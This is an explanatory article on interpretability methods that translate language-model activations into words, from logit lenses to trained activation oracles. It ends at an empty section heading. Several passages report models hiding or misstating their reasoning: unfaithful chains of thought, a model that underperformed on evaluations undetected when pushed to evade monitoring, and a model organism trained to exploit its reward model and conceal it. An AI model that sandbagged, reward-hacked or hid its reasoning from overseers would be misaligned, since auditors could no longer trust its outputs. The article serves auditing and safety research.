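# How reliably can a language model's internal vectors be translated into words, including when the model hides its reasoning?

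## What does it mean to translate a model's internal vectors into words?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and puts out the next word or piece of a word. In between, it works only with numbers, arranged in long lists called vectors. Researchers have built several methods, called decoders, that turn one of these vectors into English, from a few words to a few paragraphs of description. The text a decoder produces is a readout, and the model whose vectors it reads is the target model. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used a decoder to check new models for suspicions that never appeared in their written output. People still disagree about how reliable readouts are, partly because "reliable" can mean several things.

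### From a prompt to an activation

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes a benchmark by Blank and colleagues that includes the prompt "The chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26 is". The right continuation is "Fe", and a person would reach it by first thinking of the word "iron", which doesn't appear in the prompt.

The model first splits the prompt into about a dozen tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up a starting vector for each token. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each vector holds 3,584 numbers. The vectors then pass through 28 layers in this model. Each layer computes an update from the vector at every token position and adds it to that vector. Layers can also move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "is" can take in information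 from "atomic" and "26".

The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Its value at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Even this short prompt produces more than 300 activations in Qwen2.5-7B, which together contain over a million numbers.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and picks one, ideally "Fe". One run through the layers is called a forward pass. The program then appends the new token to the text and sends the longer text through the network again, repeating this until a special token ends the process (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

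Somewhere in the middle layers, before the model outputs "Fe", the activation at "is" may represent "iron". Translating the activation means getting that word, or a sentence containing it, from the 3,584 numbers alone. Concepts generally correspond to patterns across many of the numbers, so no single number stands for iron, and nobody has a dictionary of the patterns.

It may seem odd that a vector could tell an observer more than the prompt does, since the prompt and the model's weights (the fixed numbers that training produced) determine every activation completely. Denamganaï makes the point exact. Let *Y* be the fact of interest, *T* the text so far, *H* all the activations computed from it and *θ* the weights. Then

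*I*(*Y*; *H* | *θ*) = *I*(*Y*; *T* | *θ*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An observer who knew the weights, and could work out everything that follows from them, would learn nothing new from the activations. Real observers cannot work through billions of weights. For them an activation can carry news about what the weights do, for instance about a habit that some earlier round of training left behind. If translation has anything to add to the text, this is where the addition comes from.

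### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is already in words, and companies monitor it for signs of trouble. The reason to read vectors as well is evidence that a chain of thought can omit or misstate what drove the answer.

Most of that evidence comes from experiments in which a model answers a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint before the question, such as a line claiming that a Stanford professor favors a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint changed its answer, and researchers check whether the model disclosed this in its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 on reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the rate of faithful reasoning in these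 tests was as low as 25% for some types of hint.

The answers that users see reveal even less than the reasoning traces. In a keyword count from the same work, 87.5% of reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of answers. For one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 93.0% of traces and 0% of answers.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. A keyword search counts any mention of the hint, whether or not the model admits to having followed it. In *Lie to Me*, two automatic graders produced overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any written argument is a shortened account, and leaving out one influence does not make the rest false. That seems right about the word "faithful", but someone monitoring the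 model still cannot find the cause of the answer in the chain of thought.

### Four ways for reasoning to go missing

Reasoning can be absent from the text for different reasons, and a decoder that works in one case may fail in another. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy posted on the forum LessWrong, aims to prevent misunderstandings among safety researchers discussing the subject. A slightly adapted version has four cases: silent, latent, withheld and coded reasoning.

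Silent reasoning happens within the forward pass, as with "iron" above. The number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another before the model must output a token, but models can now do a good deal of reasoning within that limit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model that OpenAI released in September 2026 on short-answer problems, with no written reasoning allowed. It estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks of a length that takes a person between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. The Astra estimate is rough. The model scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the testers added ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks and assumed that it would fail them all. Without that assumption, the estimate rises to two and a half hours.

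A latent-reasoning model is designed to pass vectors back to itself instead of writing out its steps, so no text exists for the intermediate steps. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (2025) surveys the many ways of building such systems. The designer can have the loop run any number of times, so the layer limit no longer applies. A "looped transformer", which sends a vector through the same layers several times before it produces a token, is a borderline case between silent and latent reasoning. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka has discussed rumors that Astra works this way, and he leaves open whether looping has anything to do with hiding a chain of thought.

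Withheld reasoning is reasoning that the model could have put in ordinary words but left out. The model may also write a harmless-looking account in its place, which the LessWrong taxonomy calls "dazzling". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

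Coded reasoning is written out in a form that readers can't understand. The model may hide a second message in innocent-looking sentences (steganography), or its language may drift into a private shorthand. OpenAI reports no sign of steganographic reasoning in Astra.

For silent and latent reasoning, the vectors are the only record. When a model withholds its reasoning or writes it in a coded form, the hope is that the vectors hold in plain form what the text omits or disguises.

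### What "reliable" can mean

People who call a decoder reliable may mean any of four very different things: that its readouts carry information about the activation, that the individual claims in them are true, that they report what caused the model's behavior, or that they stay accurate when the model or its training works against them.

Someone types "My teacher says Jupiter. Which planet has the most known moons?" and the model answers "Jupiter". Without the remark about the teacher, it would have answered "Saturn", which is correct. A decoder reads the activation just before the answer and produces "A question about moons from an astronomy worksheet; the answer is a gas giant, Jupiter."

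A careful reader could probably match that readout to its own activation among a thousand from other conversations, so it carries information, even though there was no worksheet. A fluent statement that is false or unsupported by what the model processed is called a confabulation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) centers on the argument that a sentence can hold enough information to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly. Similarly, a person can pick a stranger out of a crowd from a description that gets his profession wrong.

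Now suppose the readout had been "A question about moons that mentions a teacher; the answer is Jupiter." Every claim in it is true, but it omits what a supervisor would most want to know: that the teacher's remark swayed the model's answer. A readout of "Going along with the teacher's answer" would include that. But if a company then trained the model further and penalized it whenever a readout mentioned deference, the model might keep deferring while its activations shifted, until the readouts were only about moons again. The decoder would be unchanged, but its earlier record would no longer be a reason to trust it.

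A readout can make a true claim that isn't grounded in the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim on both truth and grounding, which gives four cases, and the true but ungrounded claim is the difficult one. Many decoders are themselves language models with plenty of general knowledge. One of them might write "Saturn" simply because questions about moons tend to involve Saturn, and be right without having read anything from the activation. Such guesses go wrong when the target model does something unusual, which is exactly when someone would consult the decoder. The paper explicitly does not use "faithfulness" for whether a readout describes the model's later computation, so a high faithfulness score would not show whether what the readout describes affects what the model does next.

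### Checking a readout without an answer key

A translation of a model's activations is hard to check because nobody can read activations directly, whereas any French speaker can check a translation from French. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that its developers cannot directly check an explanation, because they do not know what the activation encodes. The model's own account cannot settle the matter, because the reliability of that account is in doubt. Alignment researchers call the general problem "eliciting latent knowledge", and every test of a decoder has to work around it.

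The easiest way to check a readout is to test its claims about facts that the text settles. In one of Anthropic's examples, a readout wrongly attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to the prompt, an error anyone can spot by reading the prompt. Researchers can check thousands of such claims. But as Denamganaï stresses, a monitor who can read the text doesn't need a decoder for them, so success on them doesn't show that a decoder reaches anything beyond the text. Errors are still a bad sign, because these claims are the easy case.

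*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) extends the method slightly, using English essays by writers who each have one of nine native languages. The essays need not mention the writer's native language, but the researchers have a record of it, so they can test whether a readout reveals it even when the target model would not mention it unprompted.

A second approach is to change one thing and rerun the model, as the hint experiments do. Researchers can also change the activation itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The readout at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the readout to be about a mouse, used a second model to convert both versions back into vectors, and added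 the difference to Claude's activation. When the change was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the couplet on "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were garbled. Still, the experiment gives evidence about causes, which checking a readout against the prompt cannot provide.

The remaining substitute is the model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known hidden trait. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one that Marks and colleagues had designed, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. It was trained to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes. However, training may not produce exactly the trait that researchers intended. Denamganaï cites work by Cooney and colleagues showing that many model organisms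 built to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. A trait that arises by accident may also be easier or harder to read than one trained in deliberately.

Researchers usually compare the decoder with a linear probe, a simple classifier for one chosen property. They collect activations, label each one yes or no, and fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w* · *h* + *b* is high when the activation *h* is a yes. For Qwen2.5-7B, that means multiplying each of the activation's 3,584 numbers by its own weight, summing the results, and adding *b*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that such a simple operation presumably has less capacity to invent things than a language model does, though it can miss information that the target model stores in a more complicated form. A probe also needs labeled examples and a question chosen in advance, and it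 returns a number. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it.

Denamganaï's own hint experiment shows why the comparison matters. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with no written reasoning. In some cases a rerun without the hint showed that the hint had changed the answer, and in others the model would have picked the hinted option anyway. The two kinds of transcript look alike. A probe on the activation just before the answer told them apart with an AUC of 0.73 on one set of questions and 0.72 on another. (The AUC is the chance that a random yes case scores above a random no case, so 0.5 is guessing.)

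The probe might only have been detecting when the hinted option was wrong. That shortcut could not help on questions from the first set where the model's own answer was also wrong, and on those the AUC was 0.84, with a wide interval from 0.67 to 0.96. A decoder that writes free descriptions produced 465 readouts of activations at the same position, and none mentioned a hint. Google's Gemma-3-12B showed the same pattern, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.76 and no mention of a hint in 630 readouts. Someone with only the readouts might have concluded that the activations held no trace of the hint's influence, even though the probe had detected one.

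## What can be read from a vector with simple methods?

Every language model has a last step that turns a vector into words by converting the final activation into a score for each token. The oldest decoders reuse that step. A slightly later group relies on the model's general ability to summarize and describe. Both kinds date from 2020 to 2024 and need little or no training. Researchers still use some of them alongside the trained decoders that followed.

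### The logit lens

The logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger introduced in 2020, treats a middle-layer activation as if it were the final one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as

LogitLens(*h*) = LayerNorm[*h*] · *W*.

Here *h* is the activation, and LayerNorm is the model's final normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard size. *W* is the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the rescaled vector by a column gives that token's score, or logit. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout.

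An imaginary model with two numbers per vector and three tokens in its vocabulary illustrates the arithmetic. Halfway through its layers, the activation at the end of the atomic-number prompt is (1, 7). Normalization divides this by its root mean square, 5, to give (0.2, 1.4). The columns of *W* are (1, 2) for "iron", (2, 0) for "Fe" and (−1, 1) for "the". The score for "iron" is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 1.4 × 2 = 3.0, while "Fe" gets 0.4 and "the" gets 1.2. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities, giving "iron" 81%. If the remaining layers add (6, −6), the final activation is (7, 1), and the same calculation puts "Fe" first with 72%, although the lens showed "iron" first halfway through.

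The real output is LayerNorm[*h* + all later updates] · *W*, so the logit lens leaves out the later updates. This is a reasonable shortcut if a direction that means "iron" at the last layer also means "iron" halfway through the model. It often does, because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it.

The lens tends to fail in early layers, for two main reasons according to Belrose and colleagues. First, layers may add roughly the same vector to every activation, and the lens leaves out this addition even though the last step depends on it. Second, the directions that represent things drift, so the final layers represent them differently from the early ones. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token at that position.

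The lens also favored some tokens regardless of the text. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average token probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 or 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits.

### Learned corrections

The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer before the logit lens is applied:

TunedLens(*h*) = LogitLens(*A* *h* + *b*).

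The matrix *A* converts the layer's directions into those of the final layer, and the vector *b* stands in for the missing average update. Belrose and colleagues fitted both on ordinary text, adjusting them to bring the lens's token probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The fitting took 250 training steps and did not change the model. The resulting lens had much less bias and predicted the next token better at every depth.

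Predicting the next token is a questionable goal for a decoder, though, because a lens that has learned to produce "Fe" early doesn't help someone looking for "iron". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a prompt that requires the model to work out "Mars" before answering "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onward. The plain logit lens showed fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the lower layers, then "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens scored better only because of *b*, which is the same for every input and so carries no information about the activation being read.

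Gurnee and colleagues propose a different correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. They measure how a tiny change to an activation would alter the final-layer vectors at the same position and all later ones, then average this effect over a thousand text samples. This gives a matrix *J* for each layer, and the readout is LogitLens(*J* *h*). Its top tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce at some point, not necessarily next. On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate word, the J-lens found that word more reliably than either older lens. It beat the logit lens by a modest margin on two-step factual questions and by a larger one on misspellings and rhymes. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token.

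The J-lens's output is also mostly noise in the first third of the layers, which could mean that the lens fails there or that there is nothing to find. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-lens*, provide evidence that the lens fails. They changed how the derivatives are calculated so that fewer errors build up on the way back from the final layer. In "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2, on the word "sushi", while the J-lens found it only at layer 14. In nearly all the models tested, removing R-lens directions from the activations also hurt the models' answers more than removing J-lens directions did. Early activations therefore held usable content that the older lenses had missed.

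Newer lenses are not always better, however. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models that Blank, Bhatia and Nanda tried. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. But *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a successful replication of the core claims on the much larger Qwen 3.6 27B. The corrections may help mainly in large models. Even there, Gurnee and colleagues call the logit lens very useful in practice, and it takes almost no compute to run.

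These lenses all return a ranked list of tokens, with no grammar to connect them. In the earlier example about moons, a list headed by "teacher" and "Jupiter" would not show whether the model was following the teacher's advice or doubting it.

### Asking the model to describe its own vector

Two methods from 2024 turn an activation into whole sentences by inserting it into a second prompt and letting the unmodified model write about it. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) ran the open model Vicuna 13B on the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" and copied the activation at the last token. It then ran the model on a second prompt that listed three names, each with a short description, and ended in a placeholder, "x". At a chosen layer, it replaced the vector at "x" with the copied one, and the model continued the pattern by describing what the vector stood for.

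With activations from layers 1 and 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. At layer 4 it described a title held by queens, and at layer 6 it named Diana and gave the dates of her life. The activation at "Wales" had evidently incorporated the earlier words layer by layer. Since the second prompt never mentions Diana, her name must have come through the vector. The dates could have come from the layers after the insertion, which can add general knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the information can be decoded with the help of those layers.

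Other prompts are designed to extract a specific fact, such as "The largest city in x". This approach significantly beat linear probes on six of twelve kinds of fact and clearly lost on one. For the CEO of a company, it scored 47.8% and the probe scored 5.0%. The comparison favored Patchscopes because half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe, and because its answer counted as correct if inserting the vector at any layer produced it.

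Accuracy depends heavily on the layer into which the vector is inserted. The first layer normally receives little more than the identity of a token, so a vector from the middle of the model is unfamiliar input there. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Patchscopes answered between 4% and 22% of questions correctly, depending on the kind of fact, when activations from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B were inserted into the first layer. The range was 21% to 73% when a question counted as correct if insertion at any layer gave the right answer, with results averaged over source layers 1 to 15. Some of that difference comes from the extra tries.

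Inserting the vector late causes a different problem. The early layers have already processed the literal placeholder "x", and the tokens the model writes next can still draw on the vectors this produced. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest this as a reason why their descriptions improved over the first five layers and then slowly got worse, even though they always inserted a vector at the layer it came from.

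Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, instead insert every activation at layer 3, because they hypothesize that different layers share a common format. Their prompt has five placeholders in place of the user's message, each replaced by the activation, followed by a reply that begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". In one test, the model read descriptions of a text-based game, and SelfIE was used to identify which of two states an object was in. It was right 60% to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A linear probe trained on 100 examples did about as well as SelfIE.

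A model that has started a sentence will also finish it, whatever the vector contains. If SelfIE produces "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have held only "Mount Everest". Chen and colleagues therefore score each word by

P(word | prompt, words so far, activation) − P(word | prompt, words so far).

If "attraction" has a probability of 0.8 after "popular tourist" in both cases, its score is zero, and a reader should not attribute the word to the activation.

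The same tendency can make a readout false. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences describing a purple broccoli, copied the activation at "broccoli", and asked whether the color of x was green or purple, with the activation in place of x. The models tended to answer "green". Across four models, Patchscopes reported the stated color 18.84% less often on average when the object had a strongly expected color than when it did not. To correct for this, the researchers ask the same question with the ordinary word "broccoli" in place of the vector, and subtract a multiple of the resulting scores from the original ones. This discounts what the model would have answered anyway, much as SelfIE's score does, and it improved results by up to 33% in relative terms.

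Trained decoders now answer simple questions more accurately than these methods. In tests by Li and colleagues on six kinds of fact with Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes averaged 38%, and a decoder trained to answer questions about activations averaged 64%. The decoder received the activations of all the input tokens, while Patchscopes received only one. Llama also averaged 64% when given only the input text, so the decoder's higher score does not by itself show that it found information in the activations beyond that text.

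### Recovering the input words

Embedding inversion instead aims to reconstruct the text that produced a vector. It began with embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to represent whole passages. A 2023 tool called vec2text drafts a passage, computes its embedding, and revises the draft to bring that embedding closer to the original one. Li and colleagues applied the idea to activations, which they turned back into text with separate models trained on 8.8 million passages.

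The researchers then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary language model, which had no access to the activation, and asked it the same factual questions. With a reconstruction from a single activation, the model correctly answered 44% of the questions about countries' currencies, compared with 31% for Patchscopes, and 39% of those about which companies make which products, compared with 32%. It did much worse than Patchscopes on the sports that athletes play (49% against 73%) and on constellations (5% against 28%). Because the reconstructions were imperfect, these lower scores do not prove that Patchscopes extracted any information beyond what was in the input.

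A successful inversion shows that an activation still contains information about the input, but not what the model has computed from it. For the atomic-number prompt, a perfect inversion would return "atomic number 26", without the word "iron". A general-purpose decoder can also recover the nearby words internally and paraphrase them in its answer. Readers can mistake this text inversion for insight into the model.

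### Concepts longer than one token

A lens that scores single tokens can't show the phrase "black hole". It can show "black", but it could show the same token for an activation about black coffee. In a test scenario where Claude considered blackmail, the J-lens of Gurnee and colleagues showed the fragments "black" and "ext", while their "template lens" showed the full word. To build the template lens, they had Claude write passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words. They averaged the activations at the end of each word's passages and, after some statistical adjustment, used the result as the word's vector. The template lens can't show anything missing from that list of words.

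Concept Lens, introduced in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026), has the model generate candidate phrases instead of using a fixed list. It first takes high-ranking tokens from the J-lens or R-lens as possible beginnings. The model receives the original prompt with one of these tokens and completes the phrase, so "black" might become "black hole". Concept Lens then compares each candidate with the original activation. To get a vector for the candidate, it gives the model an instruction to keep the candidate in mind, followed by the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The vector is what the candidate adds to the activations in that sentence. Candidates rank higher the more closely their vectors match the direction of the original activation. On a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, where the answer is "event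 horizon", the J-lens ranked "black" eighth in Llama 3.1 8B, and Concept Lens ranked "black hole" first.

Gong, Huang and Wang tested five models on 2,400 prompts that hint at a concept without naming it. Concept Lens ranked the right concept in its top ten in at least one middle layer for 36.6% of prompts when it started from the J-lens, and for 54.5% when it started from the R-lens. The template lens did so for 21.7%, using an expanded list of 38,400 entries that still covered only about a quarter of the targets. Most of Concept Lens's failures came from its first stage, which picks the candidate concepts. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts.

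It is also unclear how much the first stage relies on the activation, because the model sees the original prompt while proposing candidates. Given the prompt and the correct first token, it completed the phrase correctly 89.9% of the time, so much of the answer can be inferred from the text. The ranking does depend on the activation. With the candidates held fixed, swapping in the activation from a different prompt moved the other prompt's concept up the list.

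Interventions provide stronger evidence. Gong, Huang and Wang removed one concept's vector from an activation and added another's. In 16% to 59% of trials, depending on the model and the lens, the answer that fits the new concept entered the top ten and the old answer dropped out. Random vectors had this effect in fewer than 2% of trials.

Concept Lens can also detect a judgment that the answer leaves out. In one pair of puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B answered "Noor is the youngest" both times, although one puzzle contradicted itself. The readout favored "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" for the other. Once a token lens exists, adapting the method to a 27-billion-parameter model takes about six minutes on one graphics processor. The success rates are hard to interpret because a model may not form the intended concept on every prompt, so some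 misses may be cases where it reached the answer another way.

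## How are language models trained to answer questions about activations?

Patchscopes and SelfIE use a model that was never trained to describe activations, and the natural next step is to train it to do this. The training requires examples of activations paired with correct descriptions, but nobody can write those descriptions by looking at the numbers.

### Questions built from hidden instructions

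In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) got around this problem by controlling what the activations were likely to contain. They gave the target model an instruction such as "Be a pirate", followed by an ordinary question such as "What color is the sky?", and kept only the activations from the question. These activations can still hold traces of the instruction because it comes earlier in the prompt. A second model, OpenAI's o1-preview, could read the instruction and wrote questions and answers about it, such as "What is the model's goal?" and "To sail the Seven Seas." The decoder had to produce that answer from only the activations and o1-preview's question.

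Some training examples included activations from the instruction itself. A decoder trained only on these could have learned to pick out a word such as "pirate" from the vector at that word, so Pan and colleagues mixed in many examples that left out the instruction's activations. The full dataset had 16,732 items, built from goals, personas and facts supplied in the prompt.

The decoder starts as a copy of the target model, in this case Llama 3 8B. A program inserts activations from layer 15 at the decoder's input, ahead of the question, and training adjusts the decoder to increase

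log P(answer | activations, question).

The answers in this dataset are educated guesses about what the activations contain. Pan and colleagues had o1-preview write the replies in the example conversations because it followed the instructions better than Llama. If "Be a pirate" had no effect on Llama in some example, the dataset would still mark the pirate answer as correct, and the decoder would learn to state something that the activations did not contain. They acknowledge that this kind of training could teach a decoder to hallucinate.

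The decoder averaged 70% correct on six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency, compared with 32% for Patchscopes and 38% for linear probes. The probes scored higher than the decoder only on the positions that athletes play. These scores are weak evidence that the decoder reads the activations, because in tests by Li and colleagues, Llama answered such questions equally well from the text alone.

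In a more informative test, Pan and colleagues told Llama to pretend to be one of 25 scientists and gave the decoder only the activations from the user's message, which did not name the scientist. GPT-4 picked the right scientist 18.7 percentage points more often from the decoder's answers than from the whole visible conversation. In one case, Llama's reply mentioned a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. When asked for the assistant's most famous discovery, the decoder answered information theory, which is Shannon's. The decoder recovered information that an observer of the conversation could not see, although Llama had read it in plain words.

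Pan and colleagues also used the decoder to steer the target model. They chose a question and the answer they wanted, then updated the target model's weights to make the decoder more likely to give that answer. Steering toward "an unbiased person" lowered the share of sentence pairs in which Llama preferred the stereotyped version from 64.3% to 60.9%. The effect is small, but it suggests that the decoder responds to something that also influences the target model's behavior.

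### How an activation oracle works

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) wanted one decoder that could answer questions very unlike those it was trained on. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model, fine-tuned to answer free-form questions about activations inserted into its prompt.

In one experiment, researchers trained a version of Qwen3-8B on biographies of invented people. Suppose one of them is Maria Silva, whose favorite food is pizza. To query the oracle, a researcher runs the trained model on "My name is Maria Silva" and records the activation at each token at layer 18, halfway through the model. The oracle's prompt consists of "Layer 18:", a row of question marks that serve as placeholders for the recorded activations, one for each, and "What is this person's favorite food?" After the oracle's first two layers process the prompt normally, a program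 adds each recorded activation to the vector at its placeholder. The remaining layers then run, and the oracle writes its answer, ideally "pizza".

The addition follows the formula

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where *h* is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder, *v* is the recorded activation, and ‖ ‖ stands for a vector's length. With only two numbers per vector, *h* might be (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* might be (40, 30), which has length 50. Rescaling *v* to length 5 gives (4, 3), and the sum is (7, 7). The oracle therefore receives the direction of the activation but not its length. This lets a researcher insert activations of very different sizes without adjusting anything.

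Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing the placeholder's vector with the activation, as Pan and colleagues had done. Doing this after the second layer made the vectors at those positions grow about 100,000 times longer during training. Adding the activation to the placeholder's vector instead avoided the problem. The exact layer mattered less. Inserting the activation one layer earlier lowered scores by 1% to 11% on Llama 3.3 70B and made no clear difference to training on two smaller models.

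The oracle's training data has about a million examples of three kinds:

- 64,000 are LatentQA questions about hidden instructions.
- 336,000 are yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, such as "Is this statement true?" for activations from "The city of Paris is in Italy."
- 600,000 ask the oracle to predict the words just before or after the place where the activations came from. The source text supplies the right answer, so researchers can produce these in any quantity.

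For Qwen3-8B, the whole training run took about ten hours on one graphics processor.

### Tests on models the oracle had not seen

The training used activations only from the original models. In their four main tests, Karvonen and colleagues applied the oracles to fine-tuned versions of those models, where the answers came from the fine-tuning or an encoded instruction, not from readable text in the prompt.

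Three of the tests used models trained to hide a secret word, the user's gender or an encoded instruction. The oracle outperformed the best earlier methods that use the model's internals on all three tests, scoring 21% against 4% on the secret word, for example. However, Anthropic notes that simple prompting was better at extracting the encoded instruction.

For the other test, Karvonen and colleagues trained six models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, mixed half and half with ordinary chat. They gave each model and its original the same harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The oracle received the differences and described what was happening in "this text". A GPT-5 agent then read ten of these descriptions, questioned both models, and guessed the topic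 of the training. A separate model graded the guess from 1 to 5.

The average grade was about 2, which an agent earned by naming the general subject, such as finance. An earlier method that combines Patchscopes with steering also averaged 2, but it needed tuning for each task. Agents that could only talk to the models did slightly worse. A grade of 4 required noticing that the training was unsafe, so the oracle helped agents identify the topic but not the danger. Higher grades may have been impossible, because only one of the six models misbehaved much outside the topic it was trained on.

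The oracles matched or beat the earlier activation-reading methods on all four tests, and matched or beat the best method of any kind on three. They also needed far less setup, since a single question replaced procedures that other researchers had built for each task. Karvonen and colleagues did do some tuning, though. On the secret-keeping tests, they wrote two versions of each question and used whichever did better on a separate set of prompts.

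Scores on the invented biographies were much lower. Karvonen and colleagues had shuffled the facts so that the oracles couldn't guess them from names. A man named Ahmed Hassan might come from Italy, for example. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, up from 5% without training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. The target models may not have stored the facts very robustly. They answered more than 80% of direct questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%.

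More varied training helped fairly consistently. Karvonen and colleagues compared training mixtures on twelve combinations of model and test, and the full mixture did best on ten. Its larger number of examples could explain this, so they also compared two mixtures of 400,000 examples each for Qwen3-8B. The one that included predicting nearby words did better on most measures, and the full mixture of a million examples did better still. The extra data was much less necessary for some models than for others. On the secret-keeping tests with Gemma and Llama, an oracle trained only on LatentQA questions already came close to the best earlier activation-reading methods.

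### What a question gives away

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewordings of a question moved scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction. One pair of wordings was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The oracles also gave false answers with great confidence. Asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one answered that users choose "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable, which had nothing to do with the assistant's reasons. The researchers used only LatentQA data for the question-answering stage, and think this narrow training probably made both problems worse.

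A question makes such errors easier because it contains information itself. In the earlier example about moons, someone might ask the oracle, "Is the model going along with the teacher's answer?" This reveals that a teacher gave an answer and leaves only two possible replies, whereas "What is the model doing?" reveals much less. An oracle that could read nothing from the activation would still answer the yes-or-no question correctly about half the time, and it could add a convincing explanation about deference to teachers.

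Training doesn't stop the oracle from guessing based on the question alone. It rewards a high value of P(answer | activations, question), and when the activations are hard to read, the oracle does best by relying on P(answer | question), which any language model can estimate from ordinary text. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and they report that the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

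Many wrong answers show the influence of the question. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) asked oracles to name a secret word from activations alone. Nearly all the wrong answers named none of the 20 possible words. Instead, the oracles gave answers like "secret", "password" or "yes", often copying a word from the question.

On yes-or-no questions, an oracle may also be biased toward one answer whatever the activations contain. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles based on Qwen often defaulted to "No". On a test for sycophancy, meaning a tendency to flatter or agree with the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. The gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated sycophantic from other replies with an AUC of 0.83,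 so the activations had influenced the oracle, but not enough to change its answer.

The order of the options can matter too, so in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the researchers asked whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", asked again with the options reversed, and averaged the results.

An oracle can also make inferences that the target model did not make. Anthropic gives the example of a target model whose activations encode several clues about a user, but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle might combine the clues and answer "Irish". Even if the user is Irish, that answer would misrepresent what the target model had inferred.

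### Reducing vague and false answers

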